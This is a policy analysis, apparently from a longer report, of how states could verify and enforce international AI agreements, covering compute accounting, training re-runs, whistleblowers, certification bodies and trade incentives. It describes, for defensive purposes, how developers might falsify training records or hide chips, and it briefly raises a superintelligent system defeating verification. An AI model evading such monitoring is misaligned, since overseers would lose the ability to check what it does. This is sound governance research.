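For example, a declared data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If verifiers confirm what the chips were doing for 66 million of those hours, the remaining 6 million would allow about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed used above. That is just below a threshold of 10²⁵, but a second such month would take the total well over it. Verifiers therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across months and sites.

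Measuring the total is hard because a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the task and the software. Power meters and other sensors can narrow this range, but they don't show what the chip is computing. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared as 10²⁵ operations actually takes 1.5 × 10²⁵, so verifiers need a good estimate of how much repetition is normal.

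Verifiers can check the declared work by repeating a small part of it. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the weights, together with the code and data it used. The verifiers choose some snapshots at random, redo the training from each to the snapshot that follows it, and check whether the results match. They would do this on a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that they supply and operate. The developer's side would control what information leaves the building.

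If a developer has falsified *m* segments and verifiers re-run a share *r* of all segments, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ.

If 300 segments of the log are falsified and the verifiers re-run a random 1% of all segments, they have about a 95% chance of re-running at least one falsified segment. If only 50 are falsified, the chance falls to about 39%, and the verifiers would have to re-run nearly 6% of the log to raise it to 95%.

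They could improve their chances of detection by asking for more frequent snapshots. If the developer divided the same work into segments a tenth as long, the 50 false segments would become 500. Re-running 1% of all segments would then have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one false segment. This would take about the same amount of computing, though the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

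These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment and never flags an honest one. In practice, the same training code can give slightly different results on different chips, or even on the same chip. If a re-run exposed a false segment only half the time, the 95% would fall to about 78%. If it wrongly flagged one honest segment in a thousand, a check of 100 honest segments would produce at least one false alarm about 10% of the time. The agreement therefore needs a procedure for handling suspicious results without accusing anyone.

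A dishonest developer might also fake a training record that passes a re-run. Verifiers can make this harder by requiring that the starting weights and the order of the training data be random and not chosen by the developer. They can also test whether each snapshot has memorised the most recent training data, as a real one should. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments, and it is not clear which combination would be enough. Scher and Thiergart estimate that partial re-running will take one to five years to develop.

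A cruder method that could be ready sooner is to wire chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. This would hinder large training runs, which need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, but finished models could still answer text questions because that takes far fewer chips. Inspectors would check the cables, and cameras would monitor them, without anyone reading the company's code. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year and think it may be one of the best options if an agreement is needed soon. However, the limits might block some permitted work, such as generating video.

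### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might notice a violation. OpenAI's paper announcing GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. These counts exclude the people who build data centres or make chips.

A whistleblower programme must let people report safely, even under a government that watches its citizens closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers run a secure office near each developer and that the developer regularly send many employees there for private visits. Since many employees go, a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informer. The verifiers could show each employee the parts of the company's declaration that relate to their work and ask whether it matches what they know. An engineer who had never heard of a violation might still notice that a declared project did not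 exist.

Employees also need a reason to risk reporting violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, with each award set at 10–30% of the resulting fine. An AI agreement could add asylum for people who report their own government.

Verifiers can interview staff and compare their answers. Staff may not want to reveal anything, but many people would find it difficult to tell the same false story in detail. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews on neutral ground and guaranteeing the staff's safety. They rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year.

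It is much less clear how well these methods would work. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 94% with 287 people, but only 18% with 20. A government would also choose the 20 most loyal people it could find. The number needed may shrink further as AI does more of the work of building AI. People would still have to run the organisation and maintain the data centres, though each might know less about what the machines were doing.

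### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so if one fails, another may still expose a violation.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Today's features are probably too weak to stop a state |
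| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters estimate the total work, and re-running confirms the declared part | Estimates are imprecise and the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie well |
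| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, a determined state could get around the three technical layers. Security features inside chips offer the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they may be the slowest to fix. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because states can attach them to existing machines.

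*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would need large investments in new equipment. According to the report, rules on mobile devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, will be much harder to verify, for political as well as technical reasons. It also concludes that near-term research and policy decisions can make verifying later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

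They estimate how verifiable different agreements would be today and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
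| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreed evaluation regime falls mainly under regulating what data centres compute, so on this estimate nobody could fully verify one today. The "yes" after five years is more impressive than it looks, because Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that the rules may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Their main proposal combines simple monitoring devices in every relevant data centre with a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where they can analyse the results without exposing secrets.

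The most recent of these assessments, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), involves researchers from both sides. Published by the Safe AI Forum in November, it discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Roughly, the first includes inspections and interviews, the second cryptographic records, and the third chip tracking and monitoring devices. Shih and colleagues are more cautious about readiness than Harack and colleagues. They say the methods vary in maturity, and think that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of governments and companies.

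### What the methods would miss

All these methods work best against large, concentrated projects, but AI development is becoming easier to spread out. In distributed training, several data centres train one model. This makes limits on connections between chips less effective and exemptions for small sites riskier. Scher and Thiergart warn that verifiers may have to monitor sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which would subject many more businesses and universities to verification. Chip tracking and whistleblowers would remain more effective, because a scattered project still needs the chips and probably involves more people.

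More efficient algorithms make a compute threshold less effective, and they also help anyone with hidden chips. The table below shows how long undeclared chips would take to train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, if training efficiency triples each year and the chips get no faster.

| Undeclared chips | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 days | 19 days | 6 days |
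| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 322 days |

After two years, 10,000 hidden chips could do in about a month what 50,000 could do in two months at the start. A registry accurate enough when the states signed would then no longer be accurate enough, even if it lost track of no more chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. It can monitor the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or research into algorithms, but both would be costly.

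The third gap is small-scale use. Baker and colleagues set out to verify only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Someone with a copy of a finished model may need just a few chips to run it, and their power use would fall within any meter's margin of error. Network taps or security features inside chips might detect it, but the other layers probably wouldn't. Country B could be fairly sure that no rival to Heron was in training and still not know whether someone was running a stolen copy of Heron in an office. A conformity rule for use therefore depends heavily on keeping the weights secure.

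AI itself could also make verification easier or harder. A trusted AI inspector could read a company's secret code, report only whether it meets the rules, and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's verification methods would work against a superintelligent system that was trying to defeat them.

### Could anyone verify a commitment from China?

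David Sacks, a leading adviser to President Trump on AI, rejects the idea of a deal. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he said in September that it would be impossible to verify whether China was keeping any AI commitment, unlike with the Soviet Union in the Cold War. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News.

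Rivals can verify an agreement without trusting each other, and their distrust is a reason to do so. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that the US made nuclear deals with Moscow for decades without trusting it. The article describes a draft design by the researcher Cankaya that would let two adversaries check what happens inside each other's data centres.

Whether verification is possible depends on the commitment. If China promised to contribute chips to a joint research centre, the US could verify this now. If China declared 500,000 chips at ten sites, inspectors could count them, provided China let them in. If it promised to run only models that had passed an agreed test, nobody could yet be confident that it was doing so. Sacks was talking about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and Harack and colleagues would agree with him that a promise that broad can't be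 verified yet.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read all the code in a data centre does not need a secure chip to report on it. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work even where states have secrets to protect. So Sacks is right about today if neither government will accept intrusive inspections, but probably too pessimistic if both will. The US would have to open its own data centres too, and the risk that this might expose secrets is as much of an obstacle as anything China does.

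His comparison with the Cold War is weaker. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of three types of nuclear agreement, finds that with enough preparation the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those governments managed with nuclear weapons. Governments also had to develop their nuclear methods over time. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles appeared towards the end of the Cold War and helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which an adviser in 1960 could have called unverifiable with some justification.

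The nuclear study's conclusion depends on preparation, however, and little has been done. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2–10 million expected for similar work. The hidden chips in the example above would cost over 100 times as much as both together. Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort, which may have barely begun. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US to speed up the development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other, partly because the work would be useful even if the worst risks never appeared.

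In the two-state model of the race, faster detection made cheating unattractive even though it was not certain to stop the cheater from winning. This counts against another of Sacks's assumptions, that verification has to be close to certain before an agreement is worth signing. If a secret run takes 58 days, inspectors who find it in the third week have caught it early, but if they take six months, the cheater may already have the model.

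The nuclear study recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that let states close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. The US and China could start with a registry of new chips, because every month without one adds more unregistered chips that somebody will later have to find.

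## Deciding who certifies whom

Suppose Heron has passed its tests, and the verifiers agree that the hospital servers run the version that passed. Someone still has to sign the certificate, and Country B has to decide whether to trust it. There are three main ways to arrange certification.

| Arrangement | Who examines Heron | What Country B relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspector | An international body | The body's own findings | Foreign staff may learn A's secrets |
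| Mutual recognition | A's regulator | B's own judgement of that regulator | It needs trust between each pair of states |
| Certified states | A's regulator | An international audit of that regulator | A good system can still make a biased decision |

### An international inspector

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would write safeguard standards, monitor and inspect frontier AI, and promote research and shared access. Ho and colleagues describe a similar organisation that might check compliance itself or with industry groups.

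An inspector of this kind would apply the same methods to Heron and its foreign rivals, and would gain nothing from Heron's sales. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company. A sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible than one saying that the lift company had.

Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA inspects facilities rather than grading national regulators. Its inspectors check that a state is not secretly working towards a weapon and report to the agency's board, which can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. Inspectors also depend on outside information. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, after which IAEA inspections found Iran in violation.

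The IAEA is a poor model for AI inspections, mainly because of whom it inspects. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspections verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare, and the nuclear powers all want to keep the bomb from spreading. An AI inspector would have to enter the leading laboratories of the US and China, and each government would suspect the inspectors of working for the other. In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) also have doubts about an "IAEA for compute" and would prefer a body with universal membership that does not divide states into haves and have-nots from the start.

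### Regulators that accept one another's results

Mutual recognition does not need an international inspectorate. If A and B trust each other's regulators, Heron's maker can have it examined once and sell it in both countries. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, runs a system like this. Its testing bodies review one another, and the system bars countries from repeating the tests. According to Trager and colleagues, this ban keeps governments from making the process more burdensome or political.

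Some industries add an accreditation body, which checks the certifiers. More than 40 organisations certify forests and wood products for the Forest Stewardship Council, for example, and a single accreditation body audits them all. Many countries have a national accreditation body too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether theirs has signed one of the two global recognition arrangements, run by the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. A signature shows that other countries recognise a country's accreditation system in general, but not that anyone there can test a frontier model.

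Mutual recognition gets harder as more states join, because *n* regulators form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The ten members of the international testing network form 45 pairs, and ICAO's 193 member states would form 18,528. A central auditor would need only 193 audits. Mutual recognition can also lead a state to accept certificates it didn't intend to accept. If B accepts A's certificates and A accepts C's, a developer might reach B's market through C's weaker regulator, unless B accepts only models that A itself tested.

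Regulators would also have to agree on methods first, as the American and Singaporean institutes found when their mathematics scores differed. Mutual recognition therefore suits a small group of friendly states. Trager and colleagues expect such a group to share information more willingly and start work sooner, but they warn that states outside it would see its standards as less legitimate and comply with them less.

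### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues' proposal is called jurisdictional certification, because their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states rather than firms or models. It would work roughly like this:

1. The IAIO and national regulators write minimum standards.
2. Each state puts the standards into law and sets up a regulator to apply them.
3. The IAIO checks the law and the state's capacity to enforce it.
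4. It certifies the states that meet the standards and helps the others improve.
5. Members restrict trade in AI products and inputs with uncertified states, which gives the certificate its force.

In one version of the standards, each state would license models, firms and data centres.

A model would need a licence if its training used more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware. The developer or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator could check that the run took place on the declared hardware. It would also control access to the finished model and require protection against theft.

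Firms that train models with more than a certain amount of compute would need their own licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips would also need a licence. Their operators would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed firms or projects, and report customers who trained frontier models. A firm that hid a large training run from the regulator would therefore also have to hide it from the data centre's operator, or persuade the operator to risk its licence.

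The figures date from 2023, and AI models have since outgrown them. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 1,000 chips running at the speed used in earlier examples would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Trager and colleagues expected the compute figure to need regular adjustment.

A small state might not be able to afford a regulator with the necessary skills, so the IAIO would monitor firms directly for any state that asked. The state would keep the power to punish them. This arrangement might also get the state's firms into foreign markets sooner, and it would help a state whose computer security was too weak to protect a developer's data. In aviation, states can similarly delegate safety oversight to a regional organisation or another state, though they remain responsible for the result.

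### How audits of states work in practice

In civil aviation, a state first submits information about its aviation system through an online platform. ICAO uses this to plan the audit and choose a team. The auditors then work through a standard list of questions about the state's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigations. They examine the government authority responsible for aviation, not the airlines. The list had 790 questions in its 2020 edition, and if the auditors can't find enough evidence that the state complies, the answer counts as unsatisfactory. The state's score is

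effective implementation = (satisfactory answers / applicable questions) × 100%

A state with 480 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions would score about 69%.

The state then corrects the faults, and ICAO checks the corrections from documents or on a follow-up visit. Between audits, ICAO can demand information, and failing to answer properly can count against the state. The most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that a state is letting somebody operate below the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk. ICAO shares the details with all its members.

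States are better at writing aviation safety rules than at applying them. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* puts their average overall score at 68.67% at the end of 2024. States averaged 78.3% on having an aviation law, but only 63.1% on continuing to inspect licence holders and 57.1% on resolving safety problems. If AI regulators show the same pattern, a certificate based mainly on a state's laws would overstate how well that state oversees AI.

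A state's performance can also get worse. In ICAO's comparison of successive audits over ten years, scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. Certificates therefore need regular renewal. From 2005 to 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year. At that rate, auditing 193 states would take almost five years. ICAO has since moved to continuous monitoring, which would suit AI better.

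An AI regulator could answer 95% of the questions satisfactorily and still have no power to refuse a licence, and an average score can hide that gap. ICAO scores its priority questions separately. An AI body should go further and withhold the certificate from any state that fails one of a few essential questions.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, gives the audited state more control. Under the rules it adopted in December 2025 (IMO, 2025), the state signs a memorandum with the Secretary-General and has to agree to the members of the audit team. The auditors check the state's laws, its enforcement, and its supervision of any outside organisations that do this work for it. Their interim report is confidential. The final report goes to all member states, but the public sees it only if the audited state gave permission before the audit. The state then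 has up to three years to correct any faults.

These terms may help explain why participation is so high. The IMO has audited 168 states, or 94% of its members, since audits became mandatory in 2016. But three years is far too long to leave a serious fault in AI oversight, because a developer could release several new models in that time. The IMO's second round of audits, which begins in July 2027, will add continuous monitoring and a public chart of how well states apply the rules.

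The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries formed to fight money laundering, pays more attention to results. In a "mutual evaluation", assessors compare a state's rules with FATF's 40 recommendations and judge whether the state achieves 11 outcomes in practice. FATF then puts states with weak systems on a public "black" or "grey" list. Trager and colleagues think the IAIO would probably assess outcomes similarly. For example, its auditors could ask a regulator for records of models it refused or delayed, and the evidence behind each decision.

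### When a state certifies its own leading firms

Country A's regulator answers to a government that may want Heron to succeed because its maker pays taxes, employs voters and keeps the country ahead of its rivals. An audit can show that the regulator has good laws and skilled staff, but it may not reveal pressure from ministers to approve one important model.

This is a bigger problem in AI than in aviation because there are so few decisions to examine. Suppose A's regulator approves 20 frontier models in a year, two of them wrongly. If international auditors re-examined five at random, they would have about a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two. If they re-examined ten, the chance would be about 76%. To be certain, they would have to re-examine 19, which would be close to inspecting firms directly. Certifying regulators would save much less work in frontier AI than it does in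 aviation, which has huge numbers of aircraft and crew, so the case for it depends more on protecting secrets.

Other states could provide a second check. Trager and colleagues would let states with frontier AI assess foreign regulators themselves, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does, and perhaps make trade conditional on monitoring individual foreign firms. They acknowledge that applying one state's law abroad would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable. A more modest safeguard would let an examiner from Country B attend Country A's decision meetings and publicly record any disagreement, but not remove documents.

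### Votes, seats and industry influence

The certifying body's members also have to decide who controls it. With one vote per country, states without frontier developers could outvote the few that have them. Wallin and Reddie warn that moving internet governance into a UN agency with this voting rule could change its priorities considerably. The leading AI states might refuse to join a certifying body under this rule. Trager and colleagues list several ways to give them more influence, including votes weighted by GDP, permanent seats and decisions by consensus.

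They see some promise in the IAEA's solution, which reserves board seats for the states that currently have the most advanced nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues count 13 reserved seats out of 35, while Trager and colleagues count ten. Under a similar rule for AI, a country that caught up would gain a seat without a new treaty. Other states would still need real influence, since the technology affects them too.

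Requiring consensus would be risky because AI changes quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on technologies with military uses, decides by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. If changing AI thresholds required consensus, a single state could keep an outdated figure in force for years. The members could instead update technical figures by majority vote and require broader agreement to extend the rules to new subjects. In either case, no state should vote on its own certificate.

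It is hard to keep standard-setting independent of industry because a few private organisations have most of the expertise it requires. Two of the IAIO proposal's 12 authors worked at Microsoft. To limit capture, the FSC divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An AI body could similarly deny companies a majority while taking their technical advice, and employ a permanent secretariat independent of its members.

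A private body can usually act faster than governments, but it has less legitimacy. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names, does parts of its job well, yet critics complain that it lacks proper oversight. The IAIO proposal leaves open whether the organisation should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups.

Governments can negotiate treaties quickly when they want the same thing. In 1944, it took 52 governments about a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues hoped that states could agree on the structure of an AI regime within six months of a summit, but no such regime exists more than three years after their proposal. They recognised that the major powers' interests differ more in AI than they did in aviation.

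### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Inspection can spread the knowledge it is supposed to control. An inspector may learn how a company trains its models or which instructions bring out a dangerous ability, and a hacker may steal the inspector's files. States with weaker industries might join partly to gain this knowledge, as some are believed to have done at the IAEA. But without inspection, violations can go unnoticed. The US rejected one proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. Under the convention, which still has no formal inspections, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it.

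Trager and colleagues' main reply is that national regulators can act as a firewall. Only A's regulator would see inside Heron's maker, and the IAIO would see how the regulator works. They add that many standards need little secret knowledge. For example, an international body doesn't need to know how a model was trained to require tests of whether it gives instructions for terrorism.

If a standard does depend on secrets, the IAIO could handle them much as the IAEA handles national intelligence. The IAEA began to consider information from intelligence services after the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq. It limits access to a few staff, has them sign non-disclosure agreements and punishes leaks. States can brief the director general in private. A state could also recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining why, though other members would find this less persuasive.

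Trager and colleagues concede that these measures would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a company in Country A secretly discovers how to train models with a tenth of the compute. A run that used to need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would now need 5 × 10²⁴, which is below a threshold of 10²⁵. The IAIO could estimate the improvement from the model's compute and test scores, but only if somebody reported them. Trager and colleagues suggest that while only one company has the method, it may be enough for its home regulator to know. But that regulator may also want the company to stay ahead, and the firewall that protects the company's secret also shields this conflict of interest.

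Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. These early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI. It considers whether working together would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

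| Area of cooperation | Why it may be safe to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims that a state has already made | Inspectors may see security systems, or a rival may plant a backdoor |
| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what both sides know | States may promote standards that favour their own firms |
| Shared infrastructure | General testing software reveals little | A rival may use shared computing power to build dangerous systems |
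| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false answers reveal little | Cyber tests may reveal secrets, and ways of drawing out a model's abilities may improve a rival's models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and protocols easier areas than infrastructure and evaluations. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. AI inspectors could likewise use instruments that both sides have examined and that record only what the agreement allows.

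Wallin and Reddie are more optimistic about sharing evaluations, because a state can explain how it tests a system without explaining how it built it. That is often true, but testing and building methods can overlap. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A hard test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

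Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so the easiest areas may not be the most useful. An agreed evaluation regime particularly needs shared tests for biological and cyber dangers, which are among the hardest to share. Jurisdictional certification partly avoids this problem. International auditors could give A's regulator models with planted faults, as in the method for estimating a catch rate, and learn how good its secret tests were without seeing the questions. They would still not know whether the regulator would report a real danger in its own country's best model.

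## Giving non-participating states a reason to join

Heron's certificate is valuable only if other states require one. Country C has lost nothing by staying out of the agreement, and its firm can still offer Country B's hospitals an untested model at a lower price. The members have to make joining worth more to Country C than staying out.

### What an outsider gains

If the member states' tests prevent an AI-assisted epidemic, people in a state that hasn't joined benefit as much as anyone else. That state's firms also avoid the cost of tests and safeguards, and they may overtake rivals that are waiting for approval.

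Economists call this free-riding. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, analyses it for climate policy, where a country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only part of the benefit. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets

carbon price = its share of world output × the worldwide damage from one tonne of emissions

With ten equal countries, each would set a tenth of the efficient price. A voluntary treaty helps little, because the agreed price and each member's gain from leaving both rise as more countries join. In this model the only stable groups have two or three members.

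One free-rider could do more damage to an AI agreement than to a climate agreement. A country that refuses to cut its emissions undoes only its own share of the work, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that a single reckless AI project outside an agreement could cancel out the caution of all the members. Such a project would also endanger the country that builds it, so a government that takes the risk seriously has less reason to free-ride than a polluter has. Free-riding is most tempting for governments that think the danger is small, and for states that build no frontier AI and simply want to avoid the paperwork.

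States that stay outside the agreement also make joining less attractive to others. MIRI points out that members have to pay to monitor these states, which is a heavy burden for small countries while the agreement has few members. Researchers may move to countries without the rules, and firms that face cheaper foreign rivals will lobby their own governments not to join.

### Closing the members' markets

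Trager and colleagues propose that members allow the import or sale of AI products only if every state in the supply chain is certified. This would ban the cheap model from Country C, as well as medical-records software written in Country B that sends its queries to that model.

Customs officers can't stop software at a port, and buyers may not know which model a product uses. Timber has a similar problem because certified wood looks like any other wood, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies every firm that handles it. For AI, the law could require sellers to declare which models their products use and to keep signed records. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies close their markets to uncertified AI agents, and suggests cryptographic proof of origin and programmable payment systems. Free downloads of open-weight models would need other measures.

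The members also have to decide how much of the supply chain the ban covers. If a model from Country C only helped to design a car, the car contains no AI from C, but a strict reading of the ban would still cover it. Starting with products that run an uncertified model while in use would be more practical.

Whether a ban persuades a state to join depends on how much of its market the members control. Suppose C's firms sell AI worth $10 billion a year at a 30% profit margin, and complying with the standard would cost them 10% of revenue. If C joins, they keep a profit of $2 billion. If it stays out, they keep the $3 billion minus whatever they earned in the members' markets. When members make up a quarter of C's market, staying out leaves $2.25 billion and is the better choice. When they make up half, it leaves only $1.5 billion, so C should join. The break-even point is one third. In general,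 a state gains by joining if

*m* > *b* / *p*

where *m* is the members' share of its market, *b* is the value of staying out as a share of revenue, and *p* is the profit margin.

C's government might also value the freedom to build untested systems, perhaps because it hopes for a military lead. If that freedom is worth another $3 billion a year, staying out is worth 40% of revenue in total. C's entire profit from AI is 30% of revenue, so no market share is enough to make it join.

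| Value of staying out | Members' share needed at a 30% margin | At a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue | 33% | 17% |
| 20% of revenue | 67% | 33% |
| 40% of revenue | No share is enough | 67% |

The members cannot close C's home market. If C's firms make 70% of their sales at home, the members can take away at most 30% of those firms' sales, and C would stay out even in the easy case with a 10% compliance cost. A stricter standard also makes joining less attractive. If compliance cost 25% of revenue instead of 10%, the members would need to control 83% of C's market to get C to join.

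The example treats the profits of C's firms as C's national interest, although governments also listen to consumers and generals. It also assumes that the firms can't make a compliant version just for export, because the agreement certifies states rather than models. Even a careful firm in C therefore loses its foreign customers until its government joins, which is hard on the firm but gives it a strong reason to lobby for membership.

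### Withholding chips and models

A state that sells no AI abroad would not be hurt by an import ban, but it may still need foreign chips and models. Trager and colleagues propose that members export these only to certified states. This would require a "no undercut" policy, meaning that no member could make a sale that another had refused. Groups that control exports of missile, nuclear and chemical technology already have such policies, and some of the chemicals they cover have many harmless uses.

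MIRI thinks a coalition including the US, China and their close allies could make it almost impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the market for the memory these chips need. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's existing stock would gradually lose its value. The members would also have to stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet.

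Withholding advanced chips from non-participants could attract states that dislike the agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that once such controls exist, a state has reason to take part just to keep its supply of chips, whether or not it supported the controls at first. However, the controls also encourage smuggling, research into training methods that need less compute, and domestic chip industries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that limits on inputs only gain time. The longer an outsider goes without foreign chips, the more it invests in making its own, and the less it will later give up to get foreign ones.

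Withholding chips gives a state a reason to join only if joining restores its access to them. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary for access but not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. This matters most for China. If the US kept to Amodei's plan of withholding advanced chips even after China was certified, access to chips would give China no reason to join. The US has to choose between using chip controls to stay ahead and using them to persuade China to join. If it chooses to persuade China, the agreement should specify what a certified state may buy.

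### Offering compute, safe AI and help

Members can also reward states for joining. MIRI proposes giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, with richer members sharing costs and providing technical help. For example, medical researchers in Country C might send a job to a data centre in Country A. The operator would check that the job was permitted, run it and return the results, so C would benefit without holding the chips or a dangerous model's weights.

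C might reasonably worry that A would cut it off during an unrelated quarrel. The agreement should therefore allow a suspension only after the certifying body has found a breach.

Scholefield and colleagues compare three incentives: joint research, sharing the benefits of AI, and trade. They find the last two the most promising. Sharing the benefits can also help the leading states, because it may win their companies new customers.

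Some states would like to comply but lack the staff. In aviation, other countries have helped by providing training. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US trained officials there, while France, the UK and Singapore hosted donated courses. Kyrgyzstan then resolved a significant safety concern. An AI body could lend testers to new regulators, which would cost far less than giving each country a share of a data centre.

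Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race in which developers choose whether to take safety precautions. Skipping them makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, careful development is better for everyone but reckless development tends to spread. In this range, penalties could slow reckless developers but also hold back innovation too much. Rewards that sped up careful developers avoided this problem. The result is only partly relevant to states, and helping developers go faster is a doubtful reward if speed is itself part of the danger. Access to AI that has already passed its tests is a safer reward.

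Rewards such as compute cost members more than the threat of an import ban, which never has to be imposed if it persuades a state to join. Members must pay for the compute every year, including for states that would have joined anyway. It makes sense to rely on market access for states that export a lot of AI and to save most of the aid for those that export little.

### Making each member enforce the limits

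Trade limits on Country C also hurt the members. Country B's hospitals want C's cheap AI model, and a chip company in Country A wants C's orders. Each member would prefer to keep trading with C while the others refuse, so the penalty itself has a free-rider problem.

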